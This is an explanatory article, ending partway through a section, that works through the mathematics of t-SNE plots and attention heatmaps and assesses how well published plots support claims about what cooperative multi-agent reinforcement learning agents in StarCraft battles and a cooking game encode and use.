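# t-SNE plots and attention heatmaps as evidence of what multi-agent policies encode

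## How the two pictures are made and what they are asked to show

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent has a policy, a learned function that turns what the agent has observed into an action. The function is usually a neural network, which computes long lists of numbers, called internal vectors, between the observation and the action. Nobody can tell what an agent has learned by looking at these numbers, so researchers publish pictures instead. A t-SNE plot is a two-dimensional scatter plot of internal vectors, arranged so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close on the page. An attention heatmap is a coloured grid of attention weights, which are the shares that different inputs get when a network adds them up. Papers on teams of agents use both pictures as evidence that the agents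 have divided up the work, noticed a teammate in trouble or agreed on a target. How well either picture supports such claims depends on how it is made, which depends in turn on how the team learns.

### A squad of ten

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles built from the video game StarCraft II. One of them, MMM2, has a convenient team to follow. The learned side has ten units: one Medivac (which heals), two Marauders and seven Marines. They face one Medivac, three Marauders and eight Marines controlled by the game's own scripted AI.

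Every unit in the squad is a separate agent with a limited view. It observes other units only within a radius of nine, and for each of them it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. It also receives the last actions of teammates in view and a little information about the terrain. It can shoot only within a radius of six. Teammates disappear from the observation both when they die and when they move out of range, so the unit cannot tell which has happened. It can move, attack a particular enemy or stop, except that the Medivac heals a particular teammate instead of attacking. The team shares a single reward, by default for damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for winning. A unit therefore cannot tell from the reward whether its own actions led to a win.

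A single observation of the battle often gives a unit too little information to act on. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) therefore defines the policy of agent *i* as a function of its whole history $h_i$ of observations and actions, written $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. In practice, a recurrent network summarizes what the unit has seen so far in a hidden state, which it updates at each step by combining the new observation with the previous hidden state.

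The ten units commonly share one set of network parameters, which speeds up learning because each unit's experience improves the policy of all. Two Marines that share every parameter can therefore have different hidden states only if their inputs differed. Some of these inputs are trivial identifiers, such as the unit type included in the observation and the index number that researchers sometimes add for each agent. If a Medivac's hidden state lies far from those of the Marines, this may show only that the network received the unit type as input.

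Training takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can have information that the units will lack in battle. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls this arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant one in current research and applications. The extra information enters through one of two devices. A centralised critic is a network that estimates, from the observations of all ten units or from the full state of the game, how much reward the team can still expect, and the algorithm adjusts each policy by that estimate. A mixing network belongs to methods in which each unit computes a value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ for each of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest value. In QMIX, a well-known method of this type, the mixing network combines the ten chosen values into one value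 for the team:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = f\big(Q_1(h_1,a_1), \dots, Q_{10}(h_{10},a_{10});\, s\big)$$

Here *s* is the full state of the game, and *f* is constrained so that it never decreases when an individual value increases. When ten units each choose the action with their own highest estimated value, they therefore also choose the joint action with the highest estimated value. As Amato notes, the mixing network is needed only during training, and the same is true of the critic. In battle, each unit uses only its own recurrent network.

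Researchers plot several kinds of internal vector. In *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a method named ACORM on this same squad, and ACORM produces two of these kinds. Each unit's recurrent network produces a hidden state of 128 numbers. A further small network turns the hidden state into a role vector of 64 numbers, meant to represent the unit's current job in the team. To train the role vectors, the algorithm periodically groups the hidden states into a few clusters by distance, using a standard procedure called K-means. It then makes role vectors more similar for units in the same cluster and less similar for units in different clusters. Messages are a third kind. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe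 a general scheme in which an agent may receive communications as well as its observation. Where the communication is learned, a message is a vector that one agent's network outputs and another's receives as input.

### From internal vectors to a t-SNE plot

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE. The method maps *n* vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, here one for each unit at each moment the researchers choose to include, to *n* points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on a plane.

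The algorithm begins by turning distances between the original vectors into probabilities. For each vector $x_i$ it computes how likely $x_i$ would be to pick $x_j$ as its neighbour, if it picked at random under a bell curve centred on itself:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ of the curve differs from point to point. The user does not set it directly but chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width that produces it. Perplexity is defined as

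$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

and works as a smooth count of neighbours. Suppose a point has three others around it, at distances 1, 1 and 3. With $\sigma_i = 1$ the probabilities come to about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the perplexity is 2.1, since the far point hardly counts. With $\sigma_i = 3$ they are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, and the perplexity is 2.9. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical settings.

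The probability that *i* picks *j* need not equal the probability that *j* picks *i*, so the algorithm averages the two:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The averaging also guarantees that every point, even one far from all others, has some influence on the final layout.

On the plane the algorithm measures similarity by a different curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

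$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE uses a different curve on the plane because the plane has less room than the original space. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. A bell curve on the plane would crowd points at moderate distances in the original space into the middle. The t-distribution has a much heavier tail. At a map distance of 3, the numerator above is 0.1, whereas a bell curve of the form $\exp(-d^2)$ gives about 0.0001. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore sit far apart on the map with little penalty, and gaps open up between groups.

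What remains is to move the points until the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$ as well as possible. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost is lopsided. Placing two near neighbours far apart costs a great deal, while placing two distant vectors side by side costs little. The algorithm starts from a tiny random cloud of points and lowers *C* by gradient descent, that is, by repeated small steps in the direction in which the cost falls. The gradient for one point is

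$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$$

and each term behaves like a spring. If two points are too far apart on the page for how similar their vectors are, the step draws them together; if they are too close, it drives them apart. (The update rule printed in the paper has a plus sign in front of the gradient. To lower the cost it has to be a minus.) Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps, and for the first 50 they multiplied all the $p_{ij}$ by four, a trick they call early exaggeration, which makes groups contract into tight, widely separated clumps that can still move past one another. The cost has many local minima, so a different random start can end in a different picture.

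The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning. The loss depends only on distances between map points, so rotating or mirroring the plot makes it no better or worse, and the Marauders' position "on the left" is not a finding.

The size of a clump in a t-SNE plot doesn't show how spread out the original points are, because the algorithm fits $\sigma_i$ to the local density and so stretches dense groups and shrinks loose ones. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they come out about equally large. Whether the gaps between clumps reflect the original distances depends on the perplexity and the number of points. The same paper plots three groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the plot gave a fair idea of the distances, but at lower settings the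 groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each group, no perplexity tested gave a good result. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a reader cannot always infer from the plot how strongly the original data cluster.

Researchers can measure how well separated groups are in the original vectors, usually with the silhouette score. For one vector, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The vector's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, and researchers average this over all vectors. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the groups are barely separated.

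Clumps may also appear when the data has no groups. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and at perplexity 2 the plot appeared to show dramatic clusters. Perplexity is especially hard to set for small teams. A plot of our squad at a single moment has ten points, each with nine possible neighbours, so the perplexity cannot exceed nine. At exactly nine, all neighbours get equal probability, and the calculation no longer distinguishes near points from far ones. The usable settings lie in a narrow range below nine, close to where noise starts to clump. Pooling many moments in one plot avoids this problem but creates another, because each hidden state is partly computed from the previous one. A point's nearest neighbours may simply be the same Marine one step earlier and one step later, and a thread of such points can look like a group.

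Much of a t-SNE plot's persuasiveness comes from its colours, which t-SNE does not produce. In one example from the original paper, each point was an image of a handwritten digit, and its colour showed which digit it was. The algorithm never received that label, so when the colours fell into separate clumps, this showed that the vectors were related to which digit each image contained. Hu and colleagues instead coloured their units by K-means cluster. K-means and t-SNE both use the distances between the hidden states, so for the hidden states one would expect colour and position to agree whatever the vectors contain. For the role vectors, that agreement is a training target. The evidence linking the clusters to jobs in the battle comes from Hu and colleagues' comparison of the clusters with screenshots of the fight, not from the colours.

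### From attention weights to a heatmap

Attention is a way for a network to combine a variable number of inputs into one vector, giving some of them more weight than others. It is the central component of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. Suppose each unit *i* has a vector $x_i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The module multiplies the query of unit *i* with the key of every unit *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each sum by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the length of the query, which keeps training stable. A softmax then turns the results into positive shares that add up to one:

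$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and the output is the sum of the values with those weights.

Suppose there are three agents, a Marine, a Marauder and a Medivac, with queries and keys of length four, so that $\sqrt{d} = 2$. The keys are (2, 0, 0, 0) for the Marine, (0, 2, 0, 0) for the Marauder and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the Medivac. If the Medivac's query is (2, 1, 0, 0), its dot products with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing these by $\sqrt{d}$ gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the Medivac's attention weights, which are 0.67 for the Marine, 0.24 for the Marauder and 0.09 for itself. The same calculation gives the other two rows of the table, using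 the queries (0, 1, 1, 1) for the Marine and (1, 1, 1, 1) for the Marauder.

| Query from | Marine's key | Marauder's key | Medivac's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Marauder | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Medivac | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

An attention heatmap is this table with each number replaced by a shade, darker for higher numbers. The darkest cell is in the bottom row, and a reader will want to say that the Medivac is watching the Marine.

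The heatmap does not show the values. If they are (1, 0) for the Marine, (0, 1) for the Marauder and (1, 1) for the Medivac, the Medivac's output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33), and the Marine contributes most of it. If the Marine's value were (0, 0) instead, the weights and the heatmap would be the same, but the output would be (0.09, 0.33) and the Marine would contribute nothing. If all three values were the same, the weights would not affect the output.

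The shades are also relative. Each row adds up to one, so a unit's weight can fall because another's rose, even if its own key did not change. In a squad of ten, equal weights would be 0.1 each, and a colour scale that runs from the lowest weight in the grid to the highest can make 0.09 and 0.11 look like opposites.

Most networks run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the network joins their outputs and passes them through one more learned matrix. A paper may print a heatmap for each head or an average, but the average can mislead. If one head gives two inputs weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averaged heatmap shows an even 0.5 for each.

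A heatmap does not show where the attention module sits in the system, which is perhaps the most important thing to find out for teams of agents. In some designs attention is part of the policy, and each unit runs it in battle. In Hu and colleagues' QMIX-based version of ACORM, it is used only in training. The query comes from a summary of the full game state, the keys and values come from the ten role vectors, and the output helps set the weights of the mixing network. Each of the four heads produces a row of ten attention weights at each moment of the battle. These attention weights can influence what the units learn, but they play no part in the decisions units make during a fight, because the mixing network is not used after training.

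### Four claims that one picture may carry

A sentence such as "the plot shows that the squad withdraws its wounded" runs together several claims, which need different evidence:

1. The picture shows a pattern, such as two clumps or a dark column.
2. The internal vectors encode some fact, meaning that someone who had only the vectors could recover it.
3. The policy uses the fact: change that information inside the network, and the action changes.
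4. This use explains the behaviour that the researchers set out to explain.

A hypothetical example shows how each claim can be true while the next is false. Let *H* be a Marine's health and *E* the closeness of its nearest enemy, both from 0 to 1. Researchers notice that the Marines that retreat are mostly hurt. They plot the Marines' internal vectors, find two clusters, and conclude that the Marines retreat because they are hurt.

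Even if the vectors are pure noise and encode nothing about *H*, a t-SNE plot with low perplexity can still show two clumps. With seven Marines, it is not hard to find an explanation that fits them.

Suppose next that the vector holds both *H* and *E*, and that the Marine falls back whenever the score $S = E - 0.5$ is above zero. Health can now be read directly from the vector, but *H* is not in the score, so changing it from 1 to 0.1 does not change what the Marine does. Hurt Marines are still the ones that fall back, because a nearby enemy both wounds them and triggers the retreat. Networks can easily end up like this, since health is one of their inputs and training need not remove information the policy doesn't use. In StarCraft the inputs contain a lot of information, and Amato counts these battles as nearly fully observable despite the limited sight range. That a hidden state encodes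 a teammate's health is therefore a weak finding by itself.

Now suppose the score is $S = E - 0.5 + 0.1(1 - H)$. With the enemy at $E = 0.45$, a healthy Marine scores −0.05 and stays, while one with $H = 0.2$ scores +0.03 and falls back. The policy therefore uses health, but health changes the decision only when $E$ is between 0.4 and 0.5. With the enemy at 0.8 the Marine falls back whatever its health, and with the enemy at 0.3 it stays. If few of the retreats in the recorded battles happened in that band, "they fall back because they are hurt" is still the wrong explanation for nearly all of them. The researchers' conclusion would be true only with a score such as $S = 0.5 - H$, under which a Marine falls back exactly when its health is below half.

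Inferences back up the list are safer but can still fail. If a policy uses a fact, its vectors must encode it, but they can do so without producing a visible pattern. t-SNE works from distances over all the numbers in a vector. If health is encoded in one of 128 numbers with a modest range, it will hardly affect those distances, and the plot will look like a shapeless cloud even though the vectors fully encode health.

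The steps are much the same for a heatmap. A dark cell for the Marine is a pattern. Whether the attention output encodes anything about the Marine depends on the value vectors. If the policy contains the attention module, whether it uses that information depends on the later layers.

Researchers can get better evidence for the later claims than the picture provides. To test for encoding, they train a probe, a small model that predicts the fact from the internal vectors. To test for use, they need an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, a message or an internal vector to see whether the behaviour changes. Poupart and colleagues recommend both kinds of method for teams of agents, and say that interpretability work in this field is still "anecdotal".

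An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it matches how the model actually reached its output. For the invented Marine, "It fell back because it was hurt" is highly plausible, since a human soldier might do the same. But it is unfaithful for every retreat under the score $E - 0.5$, and for every retreat with *E* above 0.5 under $E - 0.5 + 0.1(1 - H)$. "It fell back because *E* minus one half, plus a tenth of its lost health, came to more than zero" is faithful under the second score, but less appealing as a summary. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures only plausibility. A tidy picture next to a screenshot of the battle also persuades mostly by being plausible, because the reader supplies the story. We can check a story about the Marine against its score because we wrote the score ourselves. Trained networks, as Poupart and colleagues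 point out, have no ground-truth explanations to check against.

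## Published t-SNE plots of cooperating agents

Researchers first published t-SNE plots of learned policies for single agents playing Atari games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) plotted the last hidden layer of a network that played Space Invaders and coloured each point by the future reward the network predicted. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) made similar maps for three Atari games and recoloured them by features of the game to work out the agents' strategies. Those plots pooled many thousands of moments from one agent, whereas plots of teams often show a single moment, with one point per agent. Team plots are usually meant to show that the agents have divided up the work.

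### ROMA: role vectors that need no t-SNE

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) plots its agents' role vectors directly instead of using t-SNE. Each vector has only three numbers, so it can be drawn as a point in three-dimensional space. Apart from foreshortening on the flat page, distances in the plot are the real distances between the vectors, so any doubt about what the plot shows must come from something other than the projection.

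At each step, a small network called the role encoder turns an agent's current observation into the centre and spread of a three-dimensional bell curve. The agent's role vector is drawn at random from this curve, and a second network turns it into the weights of one layer of the agent's own value network. Two additional losses shape the role vectors. One makes an agent's role vector predictable from its earlier observations and actions, which keeps it from changing erratically between steps. The other penalises any pair of agents that have different roles but behave similarly.

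One series of plots covers a battle of ten Marines against eleven at time steps 1, 8, 19 and 27, with ten points in each plot. Wang and colleagues report that the points group by position at step 1, by remaining health at step 8 and by both at step 19. They also report that the points for dead Marines form a separate group. They conclude that the role encoder "learns to focus on different parts of the observations" as the battle changes.

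A simpler explanation is that the encoder's inputs change during the battle. At step 1 every Marine has full health, so the Marines differ in position but not in health. By step 8 some are hurt, so they differ in health too. A role encoder that weighted position and health the same way throughout the battle, or even one with random weights, could produce the same shift. The group of dead Marines doesn't require learning either. The benchmark's software gives every dead unit an observation of all zeros, so the encoder must put them all in the same place unless researchers add an identifier.

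The drawings also show only the centres of the bell curves. Wang and colleagues keep the variance at 0.1 or more, so the role vector the policy receives typically differs from the centre by 0.3 or more along each axis. A gap of 0.2 between two Marines would be visible in the drawing but have very little effect on the policy's behaviour.

On MMM2, the map with the squad of ten, Wang and colleagues plotted the agents' role vectors from the first time step at three stages of training. The ten points start in random places. After 6 million steps the Medivac stands apart, and later the Marauders separate from the Marines, while the win rate climbs. The observation contains the unit type, so the role vectors can be expected to encode it, though the timing suggests a link between the separation and the win rate. The researchers also report that the learned dissimilarity between two agents' histories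 averages 0.96 for different unit types and 0.08 for the same type. But this largely repeats what the plot shows, because the network that computes the dissimilarity learns from the same loss as the role vectors, and that loss pushes the dissimilarity up for pairs whose roles do not match.

ROMA has one advantage over many later methods, which is that its role vector sets weights in the agent's value network and so can directly affect the agent's actions. The two losses also matter, since a version without them never won on MMM2. The plots don't show which information in the role vector makes a Marine move forward or back.

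### ACORM: one set of groups for the loss and the colours

ACORM's role vectors have 64 numbers each, and Hu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot them. For one battle on MMM2, they plotted the ten hidden states as dots and the ten role vectors as stars at time steps 1, 12 and 40. The colours mark the K-means groups.

Hu and colleagues report that at step 1 the two Marauders form one group and six of the seven Marines form another. At step 12 the Marauders have joined five Marines in the attack, while the badly hurt Marines 3 and 5 have separated from them. At step 40 five Marines are still attacking, and both Marauders are in a group of dead units with Marine 5. The hidden states are crowded together at first and spread out later, while the role vectors form well-separated groups. Hu and colleagues call it "clearly verified" that the method learns meaningful role vectors associated with the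 agents' behaviour.

The separation of the role vectors is what the training asks for. The algorithm renews its K-means groups, three by default, once every 100 updates. For an agent *i* with role vector $z_i$ in group *C*, it then lowers the contrastive loss

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in C,\; j \neq i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i^\top W z_j)}$$

Here *W* is a learned matrix, and $z_i^\top W z_j$ is a similarity score for two role vectors. The numerator sums the scores of teammates in the same group, and the denominator sums the scores of all teammates.

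Suppose a Marine shares a group with four other units, and the remaining five units are in other groups. If all nine similarity scores are 0, the loss is −log(4/9), or 0.81. If training raises the four scores inside the group to 2 and lowers the five outside it to −2, the loss falls to 0.02. This calculation doesn't involve attacking, retreating or healing, so the loss would fall by the same amount if the groups reflected unit type, distance from the edge of the map or any other property that the role network can extract from the hidden state. K-means also doesn't test whether the hidden states form groups. If it is set to produce three clusters, it returns three even when the points form a single shapeless cloud.

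Hu and colleagues derive the loss from a theorem that gives a lower bound on how much information an agent's role vector carries about its role. The theorem takes the roles as given, but nobody knows the true roles in a StarCraft battle, so the algorithm uses the K-means groups instead. Training therefore increases the information that the role vectors carry about the K-means groups, but whether those groups are roles is still in question.

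Comparing the dots with the stars does not help much either. Hidden states have more dimensions than role vectors, so a single t-SNE run cannot take both unmodified. If t-SNE is run on each separately, the scale of each layout is arbitrary, so more tightly clustered stars need not mean more tightly clustered role vectors.

The first claim, that the plot of the role vectors shows a pattern, is true but nearly uninformative. The loss does not dictate which agents are grouped together. That depends on the hidden states and could have come out differently. At step 1, the groups roughly follow unit type, which is an input. At step 40, the group of dead units is accurate, but it hardly counts as a role because dead units take no part in the battle. The interesting change comes at step 12, when two of the seven Marines leave the attackers' group.

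### What the ablations and the game scenes add

Besides the plot, Hu and colleagues ran ablations. They trained versions of ACORM with one part removed, using five random seeds for each version, and compared the win rates. Removing the contrastive loss lowered win rates on the hardest maps and made results vary more from seed to seed. Removing the attention module also lowered win rates on those maps. Both reduced versions still beat QMIX.

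These are good experiments on training, and they establish that the contrastive loss helps a team learn to win, but not why it helps. The loss may give the agents usable roles, or it may simply keep ten agents with shared parameters from all behaving alike, whatever the groups mean. Another of Hu and colleagues' results fits the second explanation better. ACORM did about equally well with two, three, four or five groups, apart from a small drop on a map where five groups put each of the five agents in its own group. If the groups matched the jobs that a battle requires, we would expect the wrong number of groups to hurt performance. Training a version with arbitrary groups would help decide between the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues' ablations don't include one.

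The game scenes provide a separate kind of evidence, because the game, not the network, determines how much health a Marine has left. At step 12 the groups match the health bars, which supports the second claim, that the hidden states encode injury.

This support comes from one moment of one battle. If the two Marines were a random pair, the chance that they would be the two most badly hurt of the seven would be 1 in 21. But Hu and colleagues interpreted the groups after seeing them, and they could have given an equally good explanation if the two had been the furthest forward, the furthest back or the closest to the Medivac. If there were ten such explanations to choose from, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would fit a random pair would be about 39%.

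Hu and colleagues give better evidence in an appendix, where they plot policies trained with different numbers of groups. With three groups, all seven Marines are in one group, yet their role vectors split into two sets, and the Marines in one set have less health than those in the other. This split is much less circular as evidence than the coloured groups, because the loss pulls all seven vectors together. But with only ten points, t-SNE can produce such a split by itself. Their reading of the five-group plot also weakens the case. The Marines there fall into three groups, and Hu and colleagues take the closeness of these groups as another sign of meaningful roles, since all the members are Marines. If a split within a group and closeness between groups both count as evidence of meaningful roles, it is hard to say what plot would have counted against them.

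None of this is evidence for the third claim, that the policy uses the injury information in the role vector. The policy may not even receive the role vector. Hu and colleagues' formal definition makes the policy depend on it, but their pseudocode for the QMIX version computes an agent's action values from the hidden state alone. If the pseudocode is right, the role vectors can affect the agents only through training. Hu and colleagues concede that t-SNE loses some information, but still call the results "remarkable".

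### Clear clusters in a losing team

*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) builds a new method on top of ACORM and plots the role vectors of both at steps 1, 20, 35 and 50 of a battle. The map named in the text has eight agents, but the one named in the caption has three. At step 1 the role vectors form distinct clusters under both methods, which Goel and colleagues take as a sign that the roles have started out properly. By step 20 all of ACORM's agents are attacking together, regardless of cluster, and they go on to lose. In the R3DM team, one Stalker lures three enemy Zealots away, the other agents split into two groups, and the team wins.

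Goel and colleagues wanted to show that R3DM is better than ACORM, but the ACORM half of their comparison is more instructive for reading such plots. ACORM's role vectors formed clear clusters even though its agents all did much the same thing. This is a single battle, and ACORM wins many others, but it is enough to show that distinct clusters do not guarantee a division of labour.

R3DM keeps ACORM's contrastive loss and adds rewards for agents whose role vectors make a difference to what happens next. One of these rewards is

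$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i, z_i)\;\Big\|\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i, z_j)\Big)$$

where $\pi_i$ stands for agent *i*'s action probabilities, computed from its action values with a softmax, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The algorithm gives agent *i* the role vector of each of the *n* agents in turn, averages the action probabilities that result, and measures how far the agent's actual probabilities depart from that average. If the policy ignores role vectors, the reward is zero. The formula is thus very nearly a test of the third claim. Applied to finished ACORM and R3DM policies, it would say more about the use of role vectors than the t-SNE plots do, but Goel and colleagues present it only as a training reward.

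Their ablation points to the same conclusion as the lost battle. A version with the new rewards but without the contrastive loss, which produces the clusters, did worse than the full method but better than ACORM, which was trained with that loss.

### M2I2: a plot shaded by time

*M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to combine the messages they receive from teammates, without building groups into its loss. One of its test maps has three agents: an Overseer, a scout that knows where four enemy Reapers are, and two Roaches that have to find and kill them. Each agent's network turns the incoming messages into one internal vector. During training, a decoder reconstructs the full state of the game from this vector, and another network predicts from two successive vectors what all the agents did in between.

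Sun and colleagues plotted these vectors with t-SNE, using darker dots for later time steps. They do not give the number of points. Vectors from the search for the enemy lie far from vectors from the battle. The researchers interpret this separation as a sign of the model's "nuanced understanding of the environment".

The shading is the weak point, because vectors that merely drift over time would give the same picture. The message encoder contains a recurrent network, so each vector depends partly on the one before. In another analysis in the same appendix, Sun and colleagues define the phases by time, with the first 80% of an episode as exploration and the last 20% as battle. If the t-SNE plot follows the same division, then "distinguished by phases" means only that late vectors differ from early ones. The inputs also change, since the entries for enemies' health and position in a Roach's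 observation stay blank until an enemy comes within sight. A t-SNE plot of the raw messages might look much the same, but Sun and colleagues do not show one for comparison. Even taken at face value, the plot is not evidence of nuance, because searching versus fighting is about the coarsest distinction in the battle.

The paper has better evidence elsewhere. The decoder's error falls quickly during training, which bears directly on whether the vectors encode the game state, although a curve that levels off does not by itself show how much of the state the decoder recovers. On three maps where communication matters, removing parts of the method lowered performance, and QMIX, which has no communication, did worse. The policy also receives the vector as an input during the battle. All this makes it likely that the agents use the messages for something, but it does not show that they use a distinction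 between searching and fighting.

### Concepts, teammates and actions as colours

Other recent papers infer meaning directly from clusters. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a t-SNE plot of three randomly selected "concepts", internal vectors meant to represent interpretable factors in the team's cooperation. The paper reports "clear clustering" by concept and, within each concept, by mode of cooperation. It also says that this structure contributes to faster learning, but a scatter plot of a trained network cannot support that causal claim.

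In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), the colours mark clusters of concept vectors, and the shape of a point shows which agent it came from. The clusters are compact, and the paper concludes that the method has separated the state of the game into "distinct semantic factors". Points from different agents mix freely within each cluster, which reasonably suggests that the concepts do not simply label the agents. But separate clusters show only that the concept vectors differ from one another, not that any of them stands for something in the game. The paper also uses gradients to trace each concept back to particular allies and enemies in the observation, and this analysis bears more directly on what the concepts stand for, if anything.

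*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, contains a second clear case of circularity. To show how varied its test teammates are, the paper trains a classifier to identify the teammate in recorded episodes, projects the classifier's internal vectors with t-SNE and colours each episode by teammate. For a small foraging game, it collects 1,024 training episodes and 100 test episodes for each pairing of a teammate with its best partner. The plot is circular because the classifier was trained to separate episodes by teammate, and the colours mark the same labels. If the points come from the test episodes, their separation shows that the teammates are distinguishable, but the classifier's accuracy would measure this more exactly. Distinguishable teammates also need not be varied, because a classifier can tell two of them apart by one trivial habit.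 The vectors belong to the classifier and not to any agent, so the plot cannot show what an agent's policy encodes or uses.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots a two-dimensional projection of hidden vectors from agents that can cooperate or defect, coloured by action. At low levels of exploration, cooperative and defecting choices occupy partly distinct regions, and the cooperative region shrinks as exploration increases. The colours record what the agents did, but the network computes its action values from these vectors, so a vector must encode the choice whenever the agent takes the highest-valued action. The shrinking region is also ambiguous, because agents that cooperate less often produce fewer cooperative points to plot. The paper does not rely on the projection alone and also reports the results of interventions.

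### A plot with numbers behind it

The best-documented plot among these papers comes from a cooking game. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to make burritos with partners it has not trained with and often cannot see, because each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window of the kitchen. To get varied training partners, they first trained an encoder that compresses a recorded cook's behaviour into 16 numbers, and a decoder that turns such numbers back into behaviour. Their innovation is a second encoder that receives both cooks' observations and guides the first encoder during training.

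They recorded 12 new partners for 144 episodes each and plotted the resulting 1,728 points, coloured by partner. They state the perplexity, 50, and the starting layout. They also show plots for two encoders trained without the guide. The groups are much clearer in the guided encoder's plot than in those two, where many partners overlap.

The colours in this plot played no part in the encoder's training, which used other cooks and a loss without partner labels. Yang and colleagues also measured the grouping directly in the 16-number vectors, using the silhouette score and three scores that compare clusters with the actual partners. The guided encoder did best on all four. These scores do not depend on t-SNE, so the second claim, that the vectors encode which partner is cooking, would hold without the plot.

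The third claim does not apply here, because the agent that finally plays never receives these vectors. Yang and colleagues use only the decoder when they train that agent. A better encoder could still help indirectly if it led to a decoder that produced more useful practice partners. In one kitchen, replacing the ordinary encoder and decoder with the guided ones raised the average reward from 163 to 182, a difference not much larger than its statistical uncertainty. The same change raised the reward from 183 to 249 in agents that also had a module for estimating what the partner is doing, an increase much harder to attribute to chance.

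Yang and colleagues tested whether the policy uses the message it receives from the estimating module, a vector that does not appear in the t-SNE plot. The message contains the module's estimate of where the unseen partner may be and what the partner is likely to do. When the researchers set it to zero, the policy's action probabilities changed, most clearly after the partner had gone out of sight, and the team earned less reward.

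## Published attention heatmaps of cooperating agents

An attention heatmap shows weights that the network itself computes and uses, whereas researchers run t-SNE after training. How much the heatmap can reveal about a policy depends on which network contains the attention. In several well-known papers, including the one on ACORM, attention is in a critic or a mixing network, so the heatmap describes how the training algorithm assigned value to the agents. Other papers put attention in the acting policy, where a weight can affect what an agent does next.

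### A critic that picks out the right tower

Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called MAAC, whose critic estimates the future reward of agent *i* as

$$Q_i = f_i\big(g_i(o_i, a_i),\, x_i\big), \qquad x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $o_i$ and $a_i$ are the agent's observation and action, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ are small networks. The value vector $v_j$ depends on another agent $j$'s observation and action, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from the usual softmax over queries and keys. The critic does all of this computation. Agent $i$'s policy receives only $o_i$ and has no attention module.

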